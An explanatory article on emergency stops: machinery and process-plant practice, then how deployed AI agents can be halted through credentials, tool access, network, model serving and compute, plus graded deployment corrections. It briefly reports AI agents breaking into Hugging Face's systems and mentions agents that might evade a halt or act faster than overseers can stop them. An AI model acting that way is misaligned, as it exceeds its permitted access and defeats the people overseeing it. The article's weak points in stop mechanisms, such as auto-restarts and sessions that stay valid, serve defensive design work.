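# Emergency stops for deployed AI systems: how often they should happen, what must be investigated, and when deployment is blocked

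## What an emergency stop is for

An emergency stop lets a person halt a running machine or system with one deliberate action, to prevent or reduce harm. A familiar example is the red button beside a conveyor belt or at the foot of an escalator. Engineers provide it in case the ordinary protections fail or a danger arises that nobody foresaw.

Lawmakers have begun to apply the idea to artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a bill titled the AI Kill Switch Act reached the US Congress in July 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys these provisions and argues that the image of a switch hides most of the difficulty, because someone still has to decide who may stop a system, on what evidence, and what happens if the stop fails. Some of the systems at issue are physical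 machines, such as robots and driverless vehicles. Others are software agents, which are AI models with direct access to code, files, browsers and accounts, so they can carry out actions as well as describe them.

### Hazard, safeguard and safe state

This section uses an invented warehouse to illustrate the basic terms. Twenty mobile robots carry goods between its shelves, on the same floor where people work. Each robot runs 4,000 hours a year, so the fleet runs 80,000 robot-hours a year. All of the robots are steered by one learned planner, which is software that learned to find routes from data instead of following hand-written rules.

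The European Union's machinery regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. In the warehouse, the obvious hazard is a loaded robot in motion. Risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A safeguard is anything that lowers that risk. The regulation divides safeguards into guards, which are physical barriers such as a fence along the main aisle, and protective devices, which reduce the risk by other means. A laser scanner that halts a robot when something comes too close is a protective device.

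The safe state is the condition in which a halted system no longer threatens harm. Switching a system off often does not put it in this state. Leuze, a sensor manufacturer, gives the example of a machine with an unbraked vertical axis, which gravity can still bring down after the compressed air is shut off. The problem is worse in a chemical plant. Perez explains that a running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an operator who cuts the power or closes a valve at the wrong moment can cause the release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Even the warehouse robot, which seems an easy case, is not in a safe state if it has halted across a fire exit.

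European law already distinguishes stopping from being safe. The machinery regulation allows a remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine only to stop it, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state". The AI Act also calls for a halt "in a safe state", though Perez points out that it does not specify what counts as one.

### What is not an emergency stop

People use the word "stop" loosely, which causes problems mainly when stops are counted. *Robotics*, the 2025 International Organization for Standardization (ISO) safety standard for industrial robots, has separate entries for the main kinds, which are emergency stop, protective stop and normal stop.

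A normal stop ends ordinary work. Under the European Union's rules, every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete standstill, after which the energy supply to the moving parts must be cut. The same rules also cover an operational stop, a pause with the power left on, during which the control system must monitor that the machine stays still. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of the relevant standards committees, the 2025 robot standards call for a normal stop that suits situations such as the end of a shift and does not drop the load, partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. If a warehouse worker presses the emergency stop because it is the quickest way to clear an aisle for sweeping, the log records an emergency when the worker only needed a normal stop.

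In a protective stop, a sensor or monitor detects a condition and automatically halts the machine. The OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for industrial equipment, cites the 2011 edition of the robot standard in describing the protective stop as the function to which external protective devices connect. A protective stop occurs when the scanner halts a warehouse robot, or when the robot halts because someone has opened an interlocked gate in the fence. Engineers in process plants often use "emergency shutdown" to mean an automatic one, in which sensors register that a pressure or temperature has crossed a threshold and control logic closes valves. By the definition above, this is also a protective stop.

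A refusal differs in kind from an emergency stop because the model declines one request and keeps running for all users. The AI company Anthropic used a safeguard similar to a refusal with Claude Fable 5, a model it released on June 9, 2026. Perez recounts that classifiers, programs that sort incoming requests, diverted questions touching cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while the service as a whole kept working. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Whether this withdrawal counts as an emergency stop is debatable, since the parties disputed whether there was an emergency, but it was clearly not a refusal because it ended access to the models altogether.

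Finally, planned retirement differs from an emergency stop because no danger prompts it. An operator takes an old version out of service on a date fixed in advance, because a successor is ready or the old version costs too much to run. The distinction depends on operators being honest about why they replace a system. If the warehouse replaces its planner a month early because robots have begun cutting corners near people, calling the change a retirement leaves a safety event out of the record.

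### Why the emergency stop comes near the end

Safety engineers put several safeguards in series, so that a danger has to get past each of them before anyone is hurt, and they rank them. The European Union's regulation sets the order for machine makers. They must first eliminate the hazard by design or reduce it as far as they can, then add protective measures against what remains, and finally tell users about the leftover risk and any training or protective equipment it calls for. In the warehouse, this would mean first laying out the floor so that robots and people rarely meet, then adding fences and scanners, then training people.

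The regulation requires the emergency stop to be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them", and the stop is not the primary measure in any of these steps. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for the function, classes it as a complementary protective measure and forbids using it in place of safeguards. ISO (1996) had already called it a backup measure for use, for example, in case of failure.

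Leuze ranks the emergency stop below technical protection because it depends on a person, and this is the main reason for the ranking. Somebody has to be there, notice the danger, understand it and reach the button in time. The new robot standards also demand less reliability from the emergency stop than from the automatic protective stop. IBF Solutions reports that, by default, the protective stop must meet performance level d or safety integrity level 2, while the emergency stop must meet only performance level c or safety integrity level 1, one step lower on each of the two scales engineers use to grade safety functions. A designer may depart from these defaults after a fuller risk assessment, but the committee seems to expect the automatic stop to provide more of the protection.

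The button is still needed because an automatic safeguard responds only to the conditions its designers thought of. A scanner at shin height will halt a robot in front of a pair of legs, but it will not detect a badly stacked load that is about to fall on someone beside the robot, which a person across the aisle can see at a glance. ISO lists unexpected hazardous events and human behaviour among the things the emergency stop exists to deal with. STFC, a British research body, similarly advises providing emergency controls where the other safeguards would not be adequate when something irregular happens. The argument is stronger when a learned planner is in control, since nobody can list in advance every mistake such software might make.

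An emergency stop is useless against some dangers. The European Union does not require one on machines where it would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires. If a robot can swerve into a bystander in half a second, no one can react in time to prevent the collision, so the protection has to come from lower speed or greater distance. Software can act even faster. In one scenario in Perez, an agent sells off its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations.

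### Demands and failures

Two quantities describe how well any such safeguard performs. A demand is an occasion on which a dangerous condition calls for a safety function to act. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the function does not do its job on such an occasion. Multiply them and the result is the rate of harm:

rate of harm = rate of demands × probability of failure on demand

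Suppose dangerous situations call for the warehouse's emergency stop twice a year, and suppose it fails one time in a hundred. The rate of harm is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 a year, or one failure in 50 years on average. "On average" needs some care. Fifty years bring 100 demands, and the chance that the stop works on all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, about 37%. So more than a third of identical warehouses would get through the half-century with no failure, and about a quarter would have two or more. (The formula also counts every failure as a harm, which is pessimistic, since sometimes the person jumps out of the way.)

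The two demands a year are the events that the earlier safeguards fail to stop. The chemical industry's standard method for estimating this is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which AIChE, the American chemical engineers' institute, traces to a 1997 conference and a 2001 book. Himakuntala's *Creating a LOPA Project Report* describes it as estimating the likelihood of a harmful event from how often the initiating event occurs and how probable it is that each of a series of independent layers fails. Teaching slides from Purdue University show this as a branching tree. If any layer works, the branch ends with no accident. An accident happens only on the single path where every layer fails, so its frequency is the initiating frequency multiplied by all the failure probabilities.

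In the warehouse, suppose the planner sends a robot into someone's path 200 times a year and the scanner misses one such case in a hundred. That leaves two cases a year for the emergency stop. If it also fails one time in a hundred, the two mediocre layers together allow 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 harms a year, or one every 50 years, the same rate as before.

That sum assumes the two layers fail independently. If the scanner and the red button both act through the same controller, and the controller hangs in one case out of a thousand, both layers fail together 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 times a year. That fault alone causes one harm every five years. Adding more sensors would not help if they all fed the same controller.

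The failure probability of 0.01 for the emergency stop is also doubtful. It might be reasonable for a switch and its wiring, but the figure for the whole function has to include the person who presses it. If someone sees the danger and presses the button in time in only half of cases, the rate of harm rises from 0.02 a year to about one a year. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and lay trapped for more than twenty minutes while riders passed. None of them pressed the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes. The two incidents show how widely the human part of the failure probability can vary on one machine, though they prove little about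 the campaign.

Perez, drawing on research into human oversight, notes that people become less vigilant when they watch over a process that rarely needs them. A better scanner therefore reduces how often the emergency stop is needed, and may also leave staff less ready when it is. Multiplying the rate of demands by the chance that the stop fails is still correct, but one cannot assume that this chance stays the same as demands fall.

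Engineers also run the calculation backwards. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes how an analyst starts with a target frequency for the harmful event, works out how much risk reduction is missing, and expresses it as the failure probability that an automatic safety system must achieve. If the warehouse's owner will accept one harm in 500 years and the demands stay at two a year, the last layer may fail no more than once in a thousand demands. No plausible amount of staff training would make a person with a red button that reliable, so the owner would have to add an automatic layer or reduce the number of demands.

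### Three questions after every stop

A warehouse picker sees a robot heading straight for a colleague and presses the emergency stop button. The robot halts and nobody is hurt. The incident raises three questions.

One emergency-stop press in 80,000 robot-hours means something different from one a week, but either rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous situations there were and in how many of them nobody pressed the stop.

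If the danger was real, the planner had chosen a bad route and the scanner had failed to halt the robot before anyone pressed the emergency stop. The investigation therefore has at least two faults to explain, even though the button worked.

Releasing the emergency stop button allows the robot to restart, but it doesn't show that restarting is safe. In this warehouse, the planner that chose the bad route is also steering the other 19 robots, so the question of whether it is safe to run applies to them too. AI law so far gives little guidance on when to restart. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven. None of the forty fully specified what must be preserved after a stop or when operation may resume.

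## How emergency stops are designed in machinery and process plants

The main design rules for emergency stops on machines come from ISO 13850:2015. They apply whatever the machine's energy source, including electricity and compressed air. The standard gives few reasons for its rules, but most of the reasons are easy to work out by imagining a machine that doesn't follow them.

### The rules and their reasons

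A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. Someone who has just seen a colleague's sleeve go into a roller will not work through a menu or a confirmation message. ISO also requires that the person be able to decide to press the stop without considering the effects, so the designer has to deal in advance with any danger that the stop itself might create.

The stop must also work at all times, in every operating mode. Machines are often most dangerous during setup and repair, when someone has switched off the usual safeguards and is working close to the moving parts. In the 2006 edition of the standard, since withdrawn, ISO warned about portable control panels that a worker can unplug. In an emergency, someone may press the red button on an unplugged panel and get no response.

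Once someone presses the button, the stop overrides every other function, so a warehouse robot cannot finish its delivery first. However, it must not impair other protective functions, such as releasing trapped people or suppressing fires. Some equipment therefore has to stay on. ISO's example is the magnetic chuck, a magnet that grips a workpiece while a machine cuts it. If the stop switched off the magnet, the workpiece could fly out.

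The stop command stays in force until a person resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect before then. Without this rule, a rescuer would have to keep a finger on the button while trying to free the colleague, and a planner that kept issuing routes could restart the robot. The 2006 edition required a mechanical latch in the button, which holds even if the power fails or the software restarts. It also required whoever reset the stop to do so at the place where it was triggered. For pull-wires along a conveyor, the instructions had to tell staff to inspect the whole length of the wire and find the cause before resetting the stop.

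Resetting the button must only permit a restart, which takes a separate action, because the person at the button may not be able to see everyone near the moving parts. ISO adds that an emergency stop does not count as protection against unexpected start-up. A mechanic who climbs into a machine should isolate its power supply rather than rely on a pressed button.

Finally, people need to know what each button stops. By default, its span of control is the whole machine, but a designer may divide a line into sections if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. The designer has to consider which area is visible from the button and whether someone at the button could recognise a danger by sight, sound or smell. People must be able to identify the span at the button, preferably from a pictogram or the button's location, since reading a notice takes time.

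This last rule is hard to apply in the warehouse. A button that stops only the robot it is on is easy to understand, but one planner steers all 20 robots, and a fault in it could endanger people in several aisles at once, most of them out of sight of whoever notices first. The standard allows spans to overlap, so the warehouse could have a button on each robot and wall buttons that stop the whole fleet.

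### Stop categories

The 2006 edition fully defines the two kinds of stop that an emergency stop may use. In a category 0 stop, the machine immediately loses power to its moving parts, or a clutch disconnects them, with brakes if necessary. This suits a small belt conveyor, which friction stops almost at once. In a category 1 stop, the machine slows down under power and loses power only once it has stopped. A large centrifuge needs this because it might spin for minutes without power, while its motor can brake it much sooner.

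IEC 60204-1, the electrical standard that ISO 13850 refers to for wiring and electronics, also defines category 2, a controlled stop with the power left on. It suits a robot arm that pauses with a part in its gripper while a worker loads the next one, because the arm holds its position and can continue without a full restart.

A category 2 stop is not allowed as an emergency stop because it leaves the motor powered and relies on the control system to keep the arm still, and a faulty control system may be the reason someone pressed the button. Cutting the power prevents a wrong command from driving the motor. Raised parts can still fall, so machines that have them usually have brakes that a spring applies when the power goes off.

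ISO leaves the choice between categories 0 and 1 to the machine's risk assessment. For the warehouse robots, the choice depends on how far they travel before stopping and what happens to the load.

### How far a robot travels after the button is pressed

A robot keeps moving at full speed during the short delay before its brakes act, and then slows to a standstill. If the deceleration is constant, the distance from button press to standstill is:

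stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a warehouse robot is travelling at 2 metres per second when someone presses its emergency stop. Its brakes respond 0.2 seconds later and slow it by 2 metres per second every second. The robot travels 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 metres during the delay and 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre while braking, so it stops 1.4 metres and 1.2 seconds after the press.

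The worker also needs time to notice the danger and reach the button. If the button is within reach and this takes one second, the robot travels another 2 metres, for a total of 3.4 metres. If the worker has to run to a button on the wall and this takes three seconds, the total is 7.4 metres. Better brakes would reduce only the 1.4 metres travelled after the press.

Harder braking can also tip over a tall, unsecured load. The load begins to tip forward when the deceleration exceeds gravity multiplied by the horizontal distance from its centre of gravity to its front edge, divided by the height of its centre of gravity. With 0.3 metres to the front edge and a height of 1.2 metres, the limit is 9.8 × 0.3 ÷ 1.2, or about 2.5 metres per second squared. A category 1 stop at 2 metres per second squared stays below that limit and has a braking distance of 1 metre. Suppose a category 0 stop instead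 cuts the power and the spring brakes slow the robot at 5 metres per second squared. The braking distance falls to 0.4 metres, but the load may land on the person the stop was meant to protect. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks.

Designers can also work backwards from the available stopping distance to a safe speed. Suppose the robots come round a blind corner with 1 metre of clear floor ahead. If a scanner triggers the brakes automatically with the same 0.2-second delay, a robot can take the corner at about 1.6 metres per second and still stop in time. If a person with a one-second reaction time had to trigger the stop instead, the limit would be about 0.7 metres per second. The robots therefore need the automatic stop to run at a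 useful speed.

Stopping time also affects how fixed machines are guarded. A gate that cuts the power when opened is enough if the machine stops before anyone can reach it. If someone could reach it sooner, the European Union requires a lock that keeps the gate closed until the danger has passed.

### Keeping the stop independent, and rating it

If a robot's emergency stop button relies on software in the computer that drives the robot to apply the brakes, the button will do nothing when that computer hangs, and the robot may keep moving. This is the cheapest design because it uses a computer the robot already has. The European Union's machinery regulation requires that faults in the hardware or logic of a control system create no hazardous situation, and that nothing prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the command.

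Engineers usually give the button its own circuit, which carries current whenever the machine is allowed to run. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, which cuts the motor power and lets the spring brakes close. A severed wire also breaks the circuit, so it stops the machine instead of silently disabling the button. The 2006 edition of the ISO standard also required direct opening action, in which pressing the button pulls the electrical contacts apart through rigid parts, because a weak spring might fail to separate contacts that have stuck together. If the button breaks, ISO gives the stop command priority over the latch that holds the button in, because a button that latched without stopping the machine would mislead people nearby.

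Full independence is harder with a category 1 stop because the ordinary motor electronics often do the controlled braking. A common remedy is a separate timer that cuts the power after a fixed interval, whether or not the machine has slowed. If the warehouse sets the timer to 1.5 seconds and the electronics have failed, the robot travels 3 metres before the timer cuts the power and about 0.4 metres more under the spring brakes. The robot still stops, but after about 3.4 metres instead of the planned 1.4.

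ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, rates such circuits by performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest). Each level corresponds to a range for the average hourly probability of a dangerous failure, which is one that leaves the safety function unable to act. The last column applies these ranges to the warehouse's 80,000 robot-hours a year, assuming each robot has its own stop circuit.

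| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Expected failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.8 to 8 |
| b | 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 0.24 to 0.8 |
| c | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 0.08 to 0.24 |
| d | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | 0.008 to 0.08 |
| e | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 | 0.0008 to 0.008 |

Better switches alone cannot bring a design to the higher levels, because the rating also depends on whether the circuit has a second channel that works when the first fails, how many faults it detects by itself, and whether a single cause, such as damp or overheating, could disable both channels. A companion standard, ISO 13849-2, covers how to check a finished design, and a draft revision of it has been out since February 2026.

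If the warehouse's 20 stop circuits reach only level c, one of them will fail roughly every 4 to 12 years on average. A failed circuit is dangerous only when someone needs it, so the risk depends on how long the fault stays hidden. If staff test every button once a year, after 4,000 hours of running, the average chance that a button doesn't work in an emergency is at most about 0.000003 × 4,000 ÷ 2 = 0.006. If nobody tests them for ten years, it rises to about 0.06. The 2006 edition therefore told designers to consider periodic testing for stops that people seldom use. Even without testing, a failed circuit is much less likely than nobody pressing the button in time.

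The learned planner has no comparable rating, and producing one would be hard because its errors depend more on the situations it operates in than on how many hours it runs. This is a strong reason to keep the planner out of the stop circuit. If the button works without the planner, engineers can estimate the stop's failure rate without knowing the planner's.

### Process plants, where the order of shutdown matters

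Engineers shut down a chemical plant in steps because an abrupt halt can itself cause a release. Perez calls this a "sequenced shutdown", in contrast to the simple stop of an escalator.

In a hypothetical reactor, two liquids react and give off 500 kilowatts of heat, while a cooling system removes heat at the same rate. The vessel holds 5 tonnes of liquid, and warming each kilogram by one degree takes 2 kilojoules. If an operator cuts all the power, the feed and the cooling both stop, but the liquids already in the vessel keep reacting. The temperature starts rising at 500 ÷ (5,000 × 2) = 0.05 degrees per second, or 3 degrees a minute.

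Reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the vessel can tolerate 30 degrees more before its relief valve opens, the staff would have ten minutes at the current rate of heating. But if the reaction doubles its rate with every 10 degrees, and enough of the liquids remains to sustain it, they have just over four minutes before the valve opens and the chemicals escape.

A sequenced shutdown avoids this by closing the feed first and keeping the cooling and the stirrer running. The system lowers the pressure, closes off the vessel and switches off the rest only after the reaction has died down. The cooling pumps need a backup supply in case the mains fail. Engineers also have to choose which position a spring should push each valve into when power is lost. The feed valve should close and the cooling valve should open.

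Valves also have to move at the right speed. When a valve suddenly blocks liquid flowing through a pipe, the liquid's momentum produces a pressure surge roughly equal to the liquid's density times its speed times the speed at which a pressure wave travels along the pipe. For water moving at 2 metres per second and a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, this is 1,000 × 2 × 1,200 = 2.4 million pascals, or about 24 times atmospheric pressure. In a pipe one kilometre long, a valve that closes in less than about 1.7 seconds, the time the wave takes to travel to the far end and back, produces the full surge. A valve that closes over half a minute produces a much smaller surge but lets more liquid through.

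A shutdown sequence still satisfies the rule that one action must be enough, because an operator can start the whole sequence with one button. The same sequence can also run as a protective stop when a sensor detects excessive heat. ISO lists a "predetermined shutdown sequence" among the ways to stop a machine appropriately, and the European Union requires devices that enforce the right order wherever safety depends on it. Engineers have to work out that order before the plant runs, so they need to understand the process well enough to know what each step will do. That understanding is much less safe to assume for software agents, which later sections cover.

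### Current rules for robots and for machines that learn

In ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, Part 1 is for robot makers and Part 2 is for companies that build robots into working installations. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the 2025 revision spells out requirements for the reliability of safety functions that earlier editions only implied. Part 1 covers the three kinds of stop and how well safety functions must perform and detect their own failures.

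ISO (2025) treats the robot in Part 1 as an incomplete machine. A robot arm's own emergency stop may meet every requirement and still leave the conveyor beside it running, so whoever assembles the installation has to connect the stops. The European Union's regulation likewise requires that when machines work together, their stop controls can also halt any related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running.

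The regulation's section on stopping, which includes the emergency stop, does not apply to the travelling function of mobile machinery such as the warehouse robots. Instead, mobile machines must be able to slow down, stop and stay put safely under all the loads, speeds and gradients their makers allow. Autonomous ones must work inside a protected enclosure or detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed. They also need a remote supervisory function wherever one is relevant, and a machine that has one must not operate while that function is inactive.

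One restriction on that function looks like a drafting problem. A supervisor may stop, start or move the machine remotely only when they can see its movement and working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices are working. This makes sense for starting and moving the machine, but read literally, it also prevents a supervisor from stopping a machine whose camera has failed, which is when a remote stop might be most useful. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring the machine's control system to perform the safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders.

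The regulation also covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term it does not define. Their makers must assess the foreseeable hazards that could arise as the behaviour develops. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. If software performs a safety function in these machines, the system must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for one year.

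The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of machinery that an outside body must assess. Two of them involve machine learning, but only where the learning system performs a safety function. If the warehouse planner only chooses routes while a separate scanner and brake protect people, it probably falls outside both. If the planner also decides when to brake for a person, an outside body may have to assess it. This gives makers a commercial reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep learned software out of the stop function. It is less clear whether these categories cover a planner that learned during development and no longer changes, because its behaviour may not count as "self-evolving".

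These rules apply from 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Directive of 2006 remains in force until then. In CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), machine makers asked to postpone the cybersecurity provisions, and in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the machinery regulation. But EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August after the amendment took effect, still gives the same date, as does a paper from the Northern Ireland Assembly.

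EUROGIP explains that, under the amendment, the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must write them into the machinery regulation by 2 August 2028. So for about a year and a half, a machine with a learned safety function may have to meet the machinery rules on stopping without being directly subject to the AI Act's clause on the "stop" button.

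### When an emergency stop does not reduce risk

Like the European Union's regulation, ISO 13850 does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk. The standard also exempts hand-held machines, probably because the person using a drill, for example, can release the trigger.

The claim is doubtful even for machines that must have an emergency stop. A stop helps only if it makes the machine safe sooner than the other controls would, and if halting does less harm than it prevents. In the first section's example, the warehouse faces two dangerous situations a year and someone presses the button in time in half of them, so the stop prevents about one injury a year. If staff also pressed it for minor reasons, bringing the total to 50 presses a year, and more than one press in 50 led to an injury, for example from a falling load, the button would cause more injuries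 than it prevented.

The true figure should be far lower than one in 50 if braking is gentle and loads are secured, but one in 50 could be right if braking is hard and loads are tall and loose. The warehouse could measure the figure by braking loaded robots on an empty floor and counting how many loads fall.

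## What it means to stop an AI system

It is harder to see that a software agent has stopped than that a warehouse robot has. Perez distinguishes the model, which only produces output, from the program around it, which turns that output into action. If the model writes a request to send an email, nothing is sent until the program that holds the email account carries out the request. That program is ordinary software, so an operator can stop it whatever the model writes next, by revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys it uses), closing its account or cutting its connection.

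Each of these measures halts a different part of the system, and none of them recalls what the agent has already sent out. Suppose the warehouse also has a purchasing agent, a language model with a browser and a payment card. It checks stock, compares suppliers, places orders and pays for them, taking one action every two seconds.

### Which machine rules carry over

The rule that one action must be enough suits software well. A single control can run a prepared script that revokes all of the purchasing agent's credentials, so nobody has to log in to six suppliers' websites. Software stops can also have different spans of control, just as a warehouse can have a button on each robot and others on the wall that stop the fleet. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request,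 one session, one agent or a company's entire account. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios mentions no independent test.

Under the latching rule, a stop stays in force until a person resets it. Engineers can easily break this rule by accident. They usually configure server software to restart after a crash, and a scheduler may launch a new copy of an agent every hour. If an operator only ends the agent's process, the platform may treat this as a crash and restart the agent within seconds. A latched stop needs a record outside the agent that marks the agent as stopped, and every restart has to check that record.

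The stop categories have rough equivalents for AI agents. Revoking every credential at once resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish its current step before revoking them resembles category 1. Like a robot's controlled braking, this needs a separate timer as a backup, so that the credentials are revoked even if the step never ends. Telling the agent to pause while its credentials stay valid resembles category 2. As on a machine, this is unsuitable as an emergency stop, because the agent may be faulty and can still act.

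The rule that people may press the stop button without considering the effects carries over least well from machines to AI systems. It works for a machine because the designer knows in advance what the machine could be doing when someone presses the button. The purchasing agent could be doing almost anything that a browser and a payment card allow, so its designer can make stopping it safe only by limiting what it may do or by preparing a way to undo each kind of action.

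### Where an AI system can be halted

An operator can intervene in at least six places. The times below are rough, since systems differ.

| Where the halt acts | What stops | How fast | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators, such as motors and valves | Physical movement | A fraction of a second, plus braking time | The planner, and any machine outside the button's span of control |
| Tool access, the permission to run code, send messages or pay | New actions through the blocked tools | At the next attempted action | Actions already under way, and any tool left open |
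| Credentials | Access to outside accounts | Seconds, or an hour or more if a service honours passes it has already issued | Orders that outside services have accepted |
| Network | Traffic to and from the system | Seconds | Local processes, and jobs already handed to other companies |
| Model serving, the service that runs the model | New output from the model | Seconds | The surrounding program, its scheduled tasks, and any other model it can switch to |
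| Compute, the machines themselves | Every process on them | Seconds for a power cut, minutes for an orderly shutdown | Copies on other machines, and everything the system has already set going |

The choice affects how much an agent does before it stops. A robot has a stopping distance, and an agent has a number of further actions:

actions before the halt = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes for the halt to take effect)

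The purchasing agent takes 30 actions a minute. If a clerk takes five minutes to notice that it is buying the wrong goods and then blocks its tools, the agent will have taken 150 actions. If the clerk changes its passwords instead, and its open sessions on the suppliers' websites stay valid for another hour, it could take up to 30 × 65 = 1,950 actions.

Disconnected parts of a system may keep running after the network is cut. If the warehouse's planner runs on a central server and someone unplugs the server, the robots may continue along their last routes. A common remedy is to send the robots a regular signal and have them brake when it stops arriving. A stop circuit that carries current whenever the machine is allowed to run works the same way. However, one faulty wireless router can then halt all 20 robots at once, wherever they are.

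Cutting off compute is the least selective way to stop an AI system, because switching off a server also ends any unrelated work on it. Axios points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one would not stop them. In 2024 an American think tank, the Center for a New American Security, proposed chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate.

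Many systems in use seem to offer few of these options. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nothing stopped the system. Where the AI acted physically or autonomously, what was missing was usually a technical means to stop it. These results are approximate because two language models coded the incidents and deciding whether a stop would have been possible involves some guesswork.

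### Graded stops

An operator doesn't always have to halt the whole system. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed five kinds of restriction that a developer could place on a model already in use. Applied to the purchasing agent, they might look like this:

- Restricting users: the warehouse locks out one employee whose instructions led to strange orders.
- Limiting frequency: the agent may take only one action a minute.
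- Removing a capability or feature: the agent can still compare prices but can no longer pay.
- Prohibiting a use: the agent may no longer buy chemicals.
- Shutdown: the developer withdraws the model from everyone, or even destroys it.

Limiting how often an agent acts leaves the fault in place but makes a later emergency stop more effective. At one action a minute, the agent takes five actions before the clerk notices the problem, instead of 150. Lowering a robot's speed also helps, because the warehouse robot needs 1.4 metres to stop from 2 metres per second but only 0.45 metres from 1 metre per second.

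O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the approach with an invented company that raises its limit on how many requests customers can make each hour. This makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and journalists later discover that some customers are using them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical uses, such as emergency services. It also contacts safety-critical customers who are not on the approved list to discuss switching them to other systems. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and adding further restrictions.

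Partial restrictions depend on knowing what has gone wrong, as the company in this story does. Taking away the payment tool helps if the fault lies in payments. If nobody yet knows why the agent is misbehaving, any partial restriction is a guess, and a full stop is the better first step. Partial restrictions are more useful before an emergency, when there is time to choose among them, or afterwards, as a cautious way to resume.

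They also work only where the developer still controls access. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models that anyone can download, because a developer can't enforce restrictions on copies it doesn't run.

Much of what they proposed can now be done with existing technology. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, classified 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model in use, and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial production. That rating means only that a major provider uses the technology, and is little evidence of how well it resists an adversary. Ansari judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A second rater checked seven of the ratings, agreeing on five and differing by one step on the other two.

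Using such controls quickly matters as much as having them. According to Axios, OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. When an automated monitor raises an alert, staff must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This default is sound because staff must pause the activity if they are still unsure. But the purchasing agent could take 900 actions in those 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases.

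### Cars that stop in traffic

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The driverless taxi company Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area (Jacobs, *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them.

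These were protective stops, since the cars halted without anyone pressing anything. Stopping to request help from staff is a sensible rule when one car needs it, but the rule fails when hundreds need help for the same reason. If staff can answer 10 requests a minute and 20 arrive, 300 requests will be waiting after half an hour, and a car that joins the queue then will wait another half hour.

At 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. and directed its cars to pull over and park so that it could bring them back to its depots in waves. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 halts of two minutes or more that day. It also reports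 that people had to clear about 60 cars by hand and that one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. These figures are second-hand, but the blocked fire engine alone shows that a stationary car is not always in a safe state.

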